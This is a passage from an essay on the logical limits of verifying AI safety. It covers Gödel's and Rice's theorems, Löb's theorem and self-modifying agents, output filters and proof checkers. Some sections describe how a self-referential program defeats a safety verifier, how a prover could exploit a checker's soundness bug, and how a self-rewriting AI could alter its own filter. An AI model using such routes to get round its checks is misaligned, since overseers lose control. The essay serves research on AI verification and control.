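When b is 0.01, the endless chain still settles at 99%, but the last checker's weight would take almost 700 levels to fall to 0.001. After three levels, p still depends almost entirely on the last checker. Even when b is 0, the slow decline that worried Hume hardly matters in practice, because it would take about 6,900 levels of checkers this good to halve our confidence. The problem in that case is that p can never be higher than the probability that the last checker is sound.

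Adding levels can also raise the final probability. Atkinson and Peijnenburg imagine a bacterium that has a certain trait with probability 0.99 if its mother had it and 0.04 if she didn't. If a distant ancestor had the trait with probability 0.7, the bacterium's own probability rises towards 0.8 as the number of generations between them grows. If the ancestor's probability was 0.95, the bacterium's falls towards 0.8. The stable value can still be low. With conditional probabilities of a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, it is only 0.2.

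Fading foundations can fail even when b is never zero. If a approaches 1 and b approaches 0 quickly enough from one level to the next, the last term doesn't vanish. In one of Atkinson and Peijnenburg's examples, the far end of the chain keeps half the weight however long the chain gets. Strict deduction is close to this case. If each claim is true exactly when the next one is, then a = 1 and b = 0, so p = q at every level and the chain alone never determines the value. This may be why the trilemma seems powerful to people who think of justification as proof.

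### Where the numbers come from

Atkinson and Peijnenburg say they are not trying to answer the sceptic. They expect the values of a and b, which supply their chains' information about the world, to come from experiments, and a sceptic can question those values too. They reply that doubts about a and b start further chains, forming a network, and that the influence of distant parts of the network fades as well. This reply helps only if someone has reasonable values to begin with.

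Ranges for a and b are enough to give a range for the limit, because the limit rises whenever either one rises. If a lies between 0.999 and 0.9999 and b between 0.5 and 0.99, the limit lies between about 0.998 and 0.9999. But if b might be as low as 0.001, the lower end drops to 0.5.

Measuring *a* is laborious. To show with 95% confidence that a sound checker's verdicts are wrong less than once in 10,000 times, testers would need about 30,000 verdicts without an error and some other way of knowing the right answer each time. Higher levels are harder to measure, because few people have verified a proof checker, let alone whatever verified it. Hume's record of past successes and failures has few entries at those levels, and using the same *a* and *b* throughout is little more than a convenience. Atkinson and Peijnenburg themselves say that this uniformity is rare.

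The value of b is even harder to estimate, because it depends on who supplies the proofs. Developers who find a soundness bug could repair it, rerun the old proofs and count how many still pass. That would give a fair estimate of b for people who make honest mistakes, and it might well be high. But it would be a poor guide to b for a prover that searches for bugs. If a prover exploits a flaw like the Lean bug of July 2026, acceptance of its proofs is no evidence that its claims are true, and b falls to the fraction of those claims that would have been true anyway.

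## What do Gödel's theorems imply for proofs about AI?

Yampolskiy counts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, published in 1931, among the obstacles to verification. They limit what a formal theory can prove, even if every checker, compiler and processor works perfectly. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a 2026 paper on AI alignment, argues from Gödel's work and a related result of Alan Turing's that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what the theorems assume and what they rule out.

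### The first incompleteness theorem

A theory, in this context, is a formal system of the kind a proof checker works with. The first theorem applies to any theory that meets three conditions:

- A program can decide which statements are axioms and whether each step follows the rules.
- The theory is consistent, which means that it never proves both a statement and its negation.
- The theory contains a certain amount of elementary arithmetic. Seven axioms about zero, addition, multiplication and the step from each number to the next are enough.

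Any such theory is incomplete, meaning that its language contains a statement the theory can neither prove nor refute. Adding that statement as an axiom settles it, but the larger theory still meets the conditions, so it has another undecided statement.

The proof turns claims about proofs into claims about numbers. Gödel gave every statement, and every finite list of statements, a code number. "List p is a proof of statement s" then becomes a relation between two numbers. Since a program can check proofs, the theory can settle every instance of this relation: for any particular p and s, it proves either that p codes a proof of s or that it doesn't. Gödel then constructed a sentence G for which the theory proves

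G ↔ no number codes a proof of G.

People often describe G as a sentence that asserts its own unprovability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against taking this too literally, and the argument needs only the equivalence. It has two halves:

1. Suppose the theory proves G. Then some number codes that proof, and the theory can confirm that it does. By the equivalence, the theory also proves that G is false, so it is inconsistent, contrary to the second condition.
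2. Suppose the theory refutes G. By the equivalence, it then proves that some number codes a proof of G. But a consistent theory that refutes G doesn't also prove G, so no number codes such a proof, and the theory can confirm this for 0, for 1, for 2 and so on. It would therefore prove that a number of a certain kind exists while ruling out every number individually.

Consistency alone does not exclude the second case, so Gödel added an assumption that does. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a more complicated sentence for which consistency is enough. The first half also shows that G is true, since no number codes a proof of it.

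This argument relies on proof checking being mechanical, so it gives us no reason to doubt a checker's verdict on a proof we already have. A correct checker will reject any supposed proof of G after finitely many steps, although the search for a proof may never end.

"Unprovable" also means unprovable in a particular theory. For example, Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the natural numbers, can't prove a theorem that Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 by other means. The theorem is about sequences that start with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1, the second replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Goodstein showed that the sequence reaches 0 from every starting number. Starting from 3, it takes five steps. Starting from 4, it climbs to 26, 41 and 60 and takes more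 than 10 to the power of 121 million steps to reach 0. So mathematicians know that a program that computes these sequences eventually stops for every starting number, although Peano arithmetic can't prove it.

### The second incompleteness theorem

A theory can express its own consistency as a statement about numbers, such as "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1". The second theorem implies that a consistent theory with slightly more arithmetic than the first theorem needs cannot prove this statement. *Gödel's theorems* (Detlefsen, 1998) explains that the proof consists mainly of carrying out the first half of the earlier argument inside the theory. The result is a theorem of the form "if this theory is consistent, then G". If the theory could also prove its own consistency, it could derive G by modus ponens, which the first theorem rules out.

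No logic of this kind can certify itself, but this is not a serious problem for proof checkers, because such a certificate would be worthless. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent, so a proof of that statement would not distinguish a consistent theory from an inconsistent one. In fact, if a theory with enough arithmetic proved its own consistency, Gödel's theorem would imply that it was inconsistent.

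Gödel's result defeated the plan of the mathematician David Hilbert, who hoped to prove powerful theories consistent using elementary reasoning that nobody doubted. If a powerful theory cannot prove its own consistency, no weaker theory it contains can prove it either. A consistency proof therefore always needs some assumption from outside the theory. Someone can ask for a proof of that assumption too, which leads to a regress of theories much like the regress of verifiers.

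Logicians have two ways of making progress despite this. One is to prove relative consistency, which means showing that one theory is consistent if another is. They do this by translating the first theory into the second so that every theorem of the first becomes a theorem of the second. For example, hyperbolic geometry denies Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. We can translate it into Euclid's geometry by reading "plane" as the inside of a circle and "line" as a chord, with a suitable new definition of distance. Any contradiction in hyperbolic geometry would then become a contradiction about chords in Euclid's geometry, so anyone who trusts Euclid's geometry can trust hyperbolic geometry too.

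A relative consistency proof reduces the number of separate things we have to trust, though it doesn't remove the need for trust. If the designers of a proof assistant can translate its logic into standard set theory, the foundation that most mathematicians use, then an inconsistency in the logic would also be an inconsistency in set theory.

The other way is to assume something that the theory cannot prove but that we have independent reasons to believe. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen used a stronger form of induction to prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Ordinary induction works because nobody can count down forever from a natural number. The ordinals continue past the natural numbers with ω, ω + 1, and eventually ω², ω^ω and ever taller towers of exponents. The first ordinal beyond all those towers is ε₀. Gentzen assumed that nobody can count down forever from any ordinal below ε₀ either.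 He assigned such an ordinal to every proof in Peano arithmetic and showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. Repeating this would mean counting down forever, which his assumption rules out, so there is no proof of a contradiction.

Peano arithmetic can't prove Gentzen's assumption. If it could, it could also prove its own consistency, because the rest of his reasoning is elementary. The argument is therefore not circular, but a determined sceptic can reject the assumption. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this kind of induction is acceptable even to constructivists, who doubt much of set theory. The proof gives some extra assurance about a theory that hardly anyone distrusted.

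### Rice's theorem

Gödel's theorems concern statements in general. Rice's theorem (1953), which Yampolskiy also uses, is closer to what people want to verify about an AI. It rules out a general test for any property of programs that is both semantic and non-trivial. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program does, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Being less than 1,000 lines long is not a semantic property, and a program can easily check it.

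*Intent-Driven Computing* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous systems, gives the example of an AI agent that must stay within its refund limit. Suppose that the agent works for a shop, and that it is "safe" if it never issues a refund of more than $100. Suppose also that someone has written a perfect verifier, which always finishes and correctly answers "safe" or "unsafe" for every program. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, describe how to build an adversary for any such verifier. Applied to the shop, the adversary runs the verifier on its own source code. If the answer is "safe", it refunds a million dollars. Otherwise, it stops without refunding anything. Either way the verifier is wrong, so no perfect verifier exists. (It may seem like cheating for a program to use its own source code, but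 there are standard ways of writing programs that can.)

A more limited verifier finds every command in the program that issues a refund. It returns "safe" if each command sits directly inside a check that the amount is no more than $100, and "not shown" otherwise. This verifier always finishes, because it reads the program without running it. It is also sound, because refunds can only be issued by those commands, and the program reaches a command only if the amount has just passed the check.

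The verifier is incomplete, however. It correctly answers "not shown" for a program that refunds whatever the customer asks for, but it gives the same answer for a safe program that only ever refunds $60 without a check. It also answers "not shown" for the adversary, because the adversary's million-dollar refund has no check around it. The adversary then stops without refunding anything, so the verifier has failed to certify a safe program but has not certified an unsafe one.

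Every sound verifier misses some safe programs, however long it runs. A monitor can eventually recognise any unsafe program by running it on more and more inputs for more and more steps until it issues a refund above the limit. If another program could eventually recognise every safe program, we could run the two side by side to decide whether any given program is safe, which would contradict Rice's theorem. Rice's theorem covers only the function that a program computes, whereas a refund is something the program does along the way. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) extends the result to observable behaviour of this kind.

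A verifier that sometimes answers "not shown" is still useful, because the programmer can add a one-line check and try again. Compilers have worked this way for decades. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) points to type systems, which restrict how people may write programs so that a compiler can decide specific properties of them. Type systems reject some programs that would have run correctly, and programmers mostly accept this.

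### From some programs to a particular AI

A version of Gödel's result does hold for safety. For any consistent theory with enough arithmetic, we can write a program that searches all possible proofs in that theory and refunds a million dollars if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. The program is safe exactly if the theory is consistent, so it is safe, but the theory cannot prove that it is. Therefore, no such theory can prove every true statement about safety.

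We can't infer from this that any particular AI is impossible to verify. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) calls that inference a misreading of undecidability. In the title, Π₁ refers to safety claims, which cover every step a system might take and are refuted by one bad step. Σ₁ refers to claims that at least one proof exists, which are settled by producing one. No program can decide which statements are provable, but mathematicians still prove theorems one at a time. Likewise, engineers can prove that a particular program is safe even though there is no general test for safety.

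It's also a mistake to call the behaviour of a single AI system undecidable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, logicians use the word in two ways. A statement is undecidable in a theory if the theory can neither prove nor refute it, and an infinite class of questions is undecidable if no program answers all of them correctly. Neither use applies to behaviour. For any single yes-or-no question about a system, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer. We may not know which, but Gödel's theorems don't show that we can never find out.

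Researchers also disagree about how far Rice's theorem reaches. A 2021 paper by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used it to argue that it is undecidable whether an arbitrary machine is, for example, intelligent, contained or moral. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, studies what it would take to decide such questions and concludes that the theorem cannot settle the matter in general.

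Gödel's theorems don't apply to every theory an engineer might use. Peano arithmetic without multiplication is complete and decidable, and so is the elementary theory of the real numbers with both addition and multiplication. The theorems don't apply to the second theory because the whole numbers can't be defined in it. The theory of the reals can describe a neural network with fixed weights if each unit adds and multiplies its inputs and replaces negative results with zero. A program could therefore determine, in principle, whether any output of that idealised network exceeds a limit over a given range of inputs, though the calculation may be impractically long.

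An AI system that nobody designed with proof in mind might be safe but not provably so. I know of no evidence that this is common, and other reasons for failing to prove such a system safe are more likely. The system may be unsafe, nobody may have managed to define "safe", or the proof may be too long to find.

Engineers can also avoid such cases by designing a system they can verify, as Yampolskiy accepts. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* therefore recommends building a system so that its safety is proved before anyone deploys it, instead of looking for a proof after building it. *Provably safe systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, proposes that AI systems should generate code together with a proof that the code meets its specification. The search for a proof may still fail, in which case the code doesn't run.

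### Machines designed to halt

Melo and colleagues apply this advice to AI alignment. They assume that we already have a judge, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI will always satisfy the judge. They stress that this result is about arbitrary AIs, and recommend building AI systems from parts and operations that engineers have already proved acceptable. They also want every system to be guaranteed to halt, meaning that it reaches a final state after a finite number of steps.

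If a system always halts and its inputs are exactly L bits long, a program can run it on all 2^L inputs and show each output to the judge. Alignment with the judge is then decidable, but the method is rarely practical. Melo and colleagues suggest 2⁸⁰ as a tractable number of cases, but 80 bits is a message of ten characters. A message of 1,000 characters has about 10^2,408 possible versions.

Their more practical proposal is a filter. The judge examines each output, and if it rejects one, the filter substitutes a harmless output that the judge is known to accept. The combined system therefore satisfies the judge whatever the model does, just as a check around each refund keeps the shop's agent within its limit. Halting matters because an output that never arrives can't be judged. A language model that stops after each reply may still run forever if an agent program keeps calling it in a loop,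 so Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the whole system to stop.

However, they overstate what halting achieves when they write that making it decidable also makes other non-trivial properties decidable. The program that searches for a proof of 0 = 1 can be changed so that it instead receives a number from the user, checks whether the number codes such a proof, and refunds a million dollars if it does. This version halts on every input, because checking a proof always finishes, but its safety still cannot be proved in the theory whose proofs it checks. Their decidable example depends as much on the limit on input length as on the guarantee of halting.

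Gumbau Mezquita (2026) raises a different objection in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, whose static part relies on the same theorems. He grants that exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, although it may take far too long. But an AI that modifies itself may become a different finite system, and he argues that we would then need a guarantee covering all possible finite systems, which no program can provide in general.

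The point about time is correct, and Melo and colleagues accept it. The other point applies to an AI that can rewrite itself without restriction, since it could rewrite its filter too. But a designer needs a guarantee only for the systems that the AI can turn into, not for every possible finite system, and the designer can limit which systems those are. For example, the filter could run on a separate machine that the AI can't modify.

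The filter's main weakness is the judge, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining it is the main difficulty in practice. The judge for a refund limit is a single comparison, but nobody knows how to write one for "does no harm". Melo and colleagues also acknowledge that a system that always halts is not necessarily aligned.

### Kolmogorov complexity and Hasan's theorem

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, looks for a limit to verification in the amount of information that an AI's behaviour contains. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. Most strings of a million random bits can't be printed by a program much shorter than the string itself. For every length n, at least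 one string has complexity of at least n, because there are 2ⁿ strings of that length but fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits.

Hasan encodes a single interaction with an AI as a string x, which contains the input, the output and the policy that the output should satisfy. P(x) is the statement that the output complies. His theorem concerns any sound theory T whose proofs a program can list. For all sufficiently large n, T cannot prove any statement of the form

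P(x) and K(x) > n.

The proof adapts an argument that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974:

1. Suppose that T does prove such a statement for some large n.
2. Write a program that goes through all the proofs in T until it finds one whose conclusion has this form for that n, and then outputs the string x that the conclusion mentions.
3. The program has to contain the rules of T, a procedure for listing proofs, and the number n. The first two have a fixed length, and writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits.
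4. So K(x) is at most a constant plus a term that grows like log n. For large n, this is less than n.
5. But T is sound and proved that K(x) > n, which is a contradiction.

For example, suppose the fixed part of the program takes 50,000 bits and n is a million. Writing n takes about 20 more bits, or somewhat more if the program has to mark where the number ends. A program of little more than 50,000 bits would then print a string that supposedly has no description shorter than a million bits.

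The theorem is correct, but it doesn't imply Hasan's corollary that no fixed, sound verifier of this kind can certify all the compliant instances whose complexity exceeds a given bound. The theorem rules out proofs that x both complies *and* is complex, but not proofs that x complies. The argument doesn't depend on the meaning of P, and would work just as well if P(x) were "x equals x". The difficulty comes entirely from proving that a string has no short description, and nobody needs to prove that to show that an output is safe.

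The corollary fails for a simple policy under which a string complies exactly when it begins with 0. Half of all strings of any given length comply, which easily satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant strings are plentiful. Some of them are as complex as we like. Yet a verifier can certify every compliant string by reading its first bit, and even a very weak theory can prove that the bit is 0.

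More realistic policies work the same way. Suppose that a self-driving car must always be able to stop before it reaches the nearest obstacle, and that x contains its speed, the distance to the obstacle and several megabytes of camera images. The images may make x extremely complex, but checking the policy takes only a short calculation with the speed and the distance. In general, if a program can decide whether each instance complies, a theory with the seven arithmetical axioms can prove every true statement of compliance, because its proofs can reproduce the program's calculation step by step. The corollary is therefore false for all such policies.

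When no program can decide a policy, such as "the program in this output never issues a refund above $100", some compliant instances can have no proof. This follows from Gödel's and Rice's theorems and has little to do with complexity. For example, a program that searches for a proof of 0 = 1, and issues a larger refund only if it finds one, is short.

Hasan's practical recommendation is better than the corollary. He proposes that a system attach to each output a certificate, which is a proof that the output complies, so that a checker only has to examine the proof. He presents this as a way around the limit on universal verification. But a certificate for a complex output is a proof of P(x), so if the corollary were true of the theory in which we write certificates, some compliant outputs could never have one. For the stopping-distance policy, every compliant output can have a certificate,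 and it need be no longer than the calculation.

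## Can a reasoning system vouch for itself or its successors?

An AI system that designs its own replacement has to decide whether to trust it. In formal logic, this is hard even if the replacement reasons in exactly the way the original already relies on. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb generalised Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and his result limits what a theory can prove about the reliability of any of its proofs.

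### Löb's theorem

Write □P for the arithmetical statement that some number codes a proof of P in a theory T. Anyone who trusts T believes that □P implies P, whatever P is. Löb's theorem restricts how much of this T itself can prove:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The derivation uses three facts about provability, which Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, lists among the standard conditions:

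- (a) If T proves A, then T proves □A, because T can confirm any particular proof by calculation.
- (b) T proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B, because joining two proofs by modus ponens makes a third.
- (c) T proves □A → □□A, which is fact (a) carried out inside T.

Gödel's method also supplies a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → P). The rest is short:

1. From the equivalence, (a) and (b), T proves □L → □(□L → P). Using (b) again, it proves □L → (□□L → □P).
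2. By (c), T proves □L → □□L. Combining this with step 1, T proves □L → □P.
3. Now suppose that T proves □P → P. Then it also proves □L → P.
4. That is the right-hand side of the equivalence, so T proves L.
5. By (a), T proves □L, and by step 3 it proves P.

If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P is equivalent to the claim that T is consistent. If T proved this claim, it would therefore prove 0 = 1, which restates the second incompleteness theorem.

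A reflection principle for a theory T is a statement, made within T, that whatever T proves is true. Alfred Tarski showed that no theory of this kind can define truth for all its own statements, so logicians write the principle as an infinite list, with an entry □P → P ("if T proves P, then P") for every statement P. T can prove an entry only if it can already prove P. For example, nobody knows whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as Goldbach conjectured. If T could prove that any T-proof of this conjecture would be correct, T could prove the conjecture itself.

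Adding every statement of the form "if T proves S, then S" to T as an axiom gives a stronger theory in which T's proofs can be trusted. But the stronger theory has proofs that T lacked, and Löb's theorem applies to it too. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) makes this point about a growing series of theories, none of which can establish unrestricted reflection for itself.

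### An agent that acts only on proofs

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) applied Löb's theorem to machines that improve themselves. They studied "tiling" agents, whose decision systems approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn.

Suppose that an agent performs an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same T. Building is also an action, so the agent needs a proof that nothing the successor does will be unsafe. The natural argument is this:

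1. The successor will perform an action b only if T proves "b is safe".
2. If T proves "b is safe", then b is safe.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

The agent can prove the first step by reading the successor's source code. The second step, that any action T proves safe is safe, is a reflection principle. If T proved this principle for every action, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove that every action is safe, including unsafe ones. A sound T cannot do that, so the agent has no proof and doesn't build the successor, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

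The agent has no such difficulty with its own proofs, and performs b when it finds a proof that b is safe. It gets stuck only when it has to approve proofs that nobody has found yet. The mathematician Nik Weaver notes in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) that a machine considering whether to rewrite its own code cannot even affirm that its reasoning before the change was sound. By the same reasoning, the agent couldn't justify leaving itself running.

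A reasoning system can't avoid the problem by predicting each of its successor's actions either. As Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares explained in "Vingean Reflection" (2015), an agent that could predict everything a smarter successor would do would already be as smart as the successor. A less intelligent agent has to reason about its successor in general terms, such as "whatever it does, it will have proved safe first". Fallenstein and Soares doubted that real agents would base all their behaviour on formal proofs, but they used proofs because they knew of no better formal model of this kind of abstract reasoning.

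### Ever weaker successors

The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ with a reflection principle for Tₙ added. An agent that uses T₃ can complete the three-step argument for a successor that uses T₂, that successor can do the same for one that uses T₁, and so on down to T₀. An agent that uses T₀ can approve only successors that use fragments of Peano arithmetic. Starting with T₁₀₀₀ makes the chain longer, but each successor still uses a weaker theory than the agent that approved it.

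Each generation may think faster than its parent, but it can prove less. For example, Peano arithmetic can't prove Goodstein's theorem, which says that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) lists this theorem among the statements for which Peano arithmetic can prove that every individual case is provable. T₁ can use reflection to infer that every case is true. So an agent using T₁ can trust that a program computing Goodstein sequences will stop, whatever number it starts from, but its successor using T₀ can't.

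Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for ways to stop the decline. According to Weaver, they constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can prove that it is right to activate the next, and no agent's deductive power drops below a level set at the start. But by Löb's theorem, no agent in such a sequence can fully trust its own theory, so each has to activate an agent with a different theory.

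Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a reflection principle in HOL4, a working proof assistant, and described it in "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" (2015). They assumed that a large cardinal exists, meaning an infinite set so big that the logic can't prove there is one. This assumption let them construct a model of the logic inside the logic. The model is a mathematical structure in which all the axioms are true, so anything the logic proves must also be true in it. For a given statement φ, their software proves that φ means the same inside the model as outside it. It then derives the theorem "if φ is provable, then φ", which depends on the large cardinal. Löb's theorem allows this because "provable" here means provable without the large cardinal assumption.

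Fallenstein and Kumar assumed an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals to handle systems that replace themselves. This works around the fixed length of the descending chain but requires much stronger axioms. Many set theorists are comfortable with large cardinals, but an engineer might reasonably ask why a robot's safety should depend on them.

An agent can also trust its successors too much. In the "procrastination paradox", which Fallenstein and Soares discuss, an agent must make sure that a button is eventually pressed, and it waits until tomorrow if it can prove that tomorrow's version will make sure of this. If every version could fully trust the next, each would wait, and none would ever press the button. Löb's theorem prevents a sound agent from reasoning this way, so a scheme that gets around the theorem must rule out the paradox by other means.

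### Agents with weaker kinds of trust

A real agent can search only for proofs up to some maximum length, but the obstacle remains because a version of Löb's theorem covers bounded searches. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies this version to DupocBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to defect. DupocBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. When it plays a copy of itself, each program's cooperation depends on the success of the other's search, so it isn't obvious that either search will succeed. The bounded theorem shows that both do if the limit on proof length is high enough, because the claim that they cooperate is self-fulfilling. Löb's theorem makes trust possible in this case, but only about that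 one carefully chosen claim.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) avoids Löb's theorem by describing agents that don't always know whether they know something, so one of the theorem's conditions fails. Such agents are confident in particular beliefs they have good reasons for, but have no general confidence in their beliefs. This may be a fair description of people, but it is not much use to an agent that relies on proofs in ordinary arithmetic, where facts (a) to (c) all hold however the agent is designed. Even dropping (c) may not be enough, because Grobner notes that Robert Jeroslow found a version of the second incompleteness theorem that needs only (a) and (b).

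Agents that weigh probabilities instead of demanding proof are more promising. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, though he didn't show that probabilistic agents would trust their successors. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) give some results of that kind in *Understanding Trust*. They define one agent as trusting another if the first would not prefer to modify the second, given the chance. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance.

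In the simplest case, the agent chooses its response to every possible observation at once. Demski and colleagues assume that its payoff depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy then produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this case unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in a single calculation and never has to trust its future decisions.

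Another theorem by Demski and colleagues covers an agent that chooses one action at a time and knows only the rule by which it will make later choices. This theorem needs much stronger assumptions. One is that each self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one observation. Another is that the agent can estimate the value of a future choice as well as if it knew what the choice would be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They call the results mathematical sketches and say that such theorems are a long way from giving significant practical advice. Even a complete theorem of this kind would show only that an agent keeps its properties, which might include bad goals.

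*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also does not attempt exact self-verification. It treats the Löbian obstacle as ruling out full certification of a successor, and proposes only approximate trust for a limited period. That may be enough for some purposes, but somebody has to decide how good the approximation must be and what happens when the period ends.

### Stronger theories and very weak ones

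Before self-improving machines became a concern, logicians had studied chains of theories that get stronger at each step instead of weaker. In his 1939 paper "Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals", Alan Turing started with one theory, added an axiom stating that the theory is consistent, did the same with the resulting theory, and continued through the infinite ordinals. He showed that every true statement of the form "no number has this property", where a program can test whether a given number has the property, is provable at some stage. In 1962 Solomon Feferman used a stronger reflection principle at each step and extended the result to every true statement of arithmetic.

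This doesn't give us a way around incompleteness, because it doesn't tell us which statements are true. Beyond the finite stages, a theory needs a program that lists the axioms added so far, and many different programs can do this for the same ordinal. The proof works by choosing a program that depends on the statement in question. To know that the program is a legitimate choice, we would already have to know that the statement is true.

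An agent that acts only on what it can prove can't move from T₀ to T₁, because it would have to accept an axiom that T₀ can't prove. People accept such axioms when they find them convincing, as many did with the assumption behind Gentzen's consistency proof.

The computer scientist Dan Willard looked for theories too weak for Gödel's theorem to apply. The usual proof of the theorem relies on repeated multiplication to produce numbers big enough to code long proofs. Willard's theories can express that 6 times 7 is 42, but they can't prove that every two numbers have a product. Each one includes an axiom stating that the whole theory, including that axiom, is consistent. Adding such an axiom to Peano arithmetic would make it inconsistent, but Willard proved that his theories remain consistent with it.

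These theories prove their own consistency, but only because an axiom asserts it. Our reason to believe the axiom is Willard's argument, which he gave in a stronger theory. In the versions that can prove that every two numbers have a sum, the axiom covers only a restricted style of proof that doesn't use modus ponens. These theories also can't prove that every two numbers have a product, which would make them a poor choice for verifying software.

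### Artemov's consistency scheme

The logician Sergei Artemov has argued since *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) that Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Gödel expressed consistency as the single sentence "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1". Artemov replaces it with an infinite list, or scheme: 0 doesn't code such a proof, 1 doesn't, 2 doesn't, and so on. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can prove each entry by calculation. Artemov also requires a "selector proof", which is a program that takes any number n and outputs a proof of entry n, together with a single finite proof in Peano arithmetic that the program always succeeds.

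Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, describes a selector that works like this:

1. Given a proof, it finds a limit on the logical complexity of the statements in it.
2. Peano arithmetic can't define truth for all its statements, but it can for statements up to any fixed complexity. The selector picks a definition that covers the proof.
3. It shows that every axiom in the proof is true by this definition and that the rules preserve truth.
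4. Since "0 = 1" is not true by this definition, it can't be the proof's last line.

This does not contradict Gödel's theorem, because Peano arithmetic proves only that every entry on the list is *provable*. To prove Gödel's sentence, it would have to show that every entry is *true*, which would take a reflection principle. Artemov's *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025) draws the boundary differently. Gödel's theorem rules out "compact" selector proofs, in which one finite set of axioms is enough for every entry, but Artemov's selector needs more and more axioms as the proofs it examines become more complex.

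Artemov argues that the list expresses what people originally meant by consistency. The axioms of Peano arithmetic also fit "non-standard" structures, which contain infinite elements besides the ordinary numbers. In some of these structures, an infinite element counts as the code of a proof of 0 = 1, though no actual proof corresponds to it. Gödel's sentence also rules out such elements, so Artemov considers it stronger than consistency. He concludes that no intrinsic logical barrier prevents AI systems from verifying their own derivations.

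One objection is that an inconsistent theory would also prove its own consistency. Artemov replies that the evidence for consistency is an ordinary mathematical argument, and that formalising it only confirms that it uses no assumptions from outside the theory. This is a fair answer, but people still have to judge that argument for themselves.

A more serious problem is that selector proofs are too easy to get. A program can check whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1. If n doesn't, the program outputs the calculation that shows this. If n does, the program uses the contradiction to derive entry n anyway. Grobner proves that this trick works for any theory with a modest amount of arithmetic, and the proof does not assume that the theory is consistent. Artemov rejects such selectors as "gerrymandered" because they are not based on a genuine argument for consistency. He points out that logicians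 also need informal judgement to decide which sentences really express consistency. But a proof checker would accept these selectors as readily as ones based on a genuine argument.

Gadsby makes the weakness precise by showing that T has a selector proof that a theory W is consistent exactly when a weak base theory can prove "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". If W is T itself, this becomes "if T is consistent, then T is consistent", which is trivially true. The same result explains why Peano arithmetic has no selector proof for the theory obtained by adding Gödel's consistency sentence to it, a limit that Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire had noticed independently in 2019. Gadsby takes no side on whether the list or the sentence is the right way to express consistency. Grobner, who extends Artemov's method to standard set theory, says the method's significance does not lie in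 challenging Gödel's theorem.

None of this lets an agent approve its successor, because approval requires one conclusion about all the proofs the successor might find, and a selector deals with each proof separately.

### Checking every proof instead

For many purposes, dealing with each proof separately is enough. For any particular number n and statement A, T can prove "if n codes a proof of A, then A". If n does code a proof of A, then T proves A, and the implication follows. If it doesn't, T can confirm this by calculation, and the implication is true because its first half is false. Gadsby credits Gödel with first noticing this. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the claim that *some* proof of A exists, and here we have a specific n to check.

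Designers can therefore treat the successor as a prover and leave the original checker in place, so the machine performs an action only if the checker accepts the successor's proof that the action is safe. Weaver similarly suggests letting the second agent think but not act. In a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

Requiring a proof that each new version is safe doesn't help on its own, since that requirement led to the Löbian obstacle. The agent can't prove that its successor's actions will be safe, but it may well be able to prove that they will all have to pass the checker, which is a fact about how the machine works. If the designers ask for that proof instead, the agent can approve one successor after another without claiming that whatever T proves is true. The designers still have to believe that claim, and their reasons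 have to come from outside T.

This arrangement gives up a good deal:

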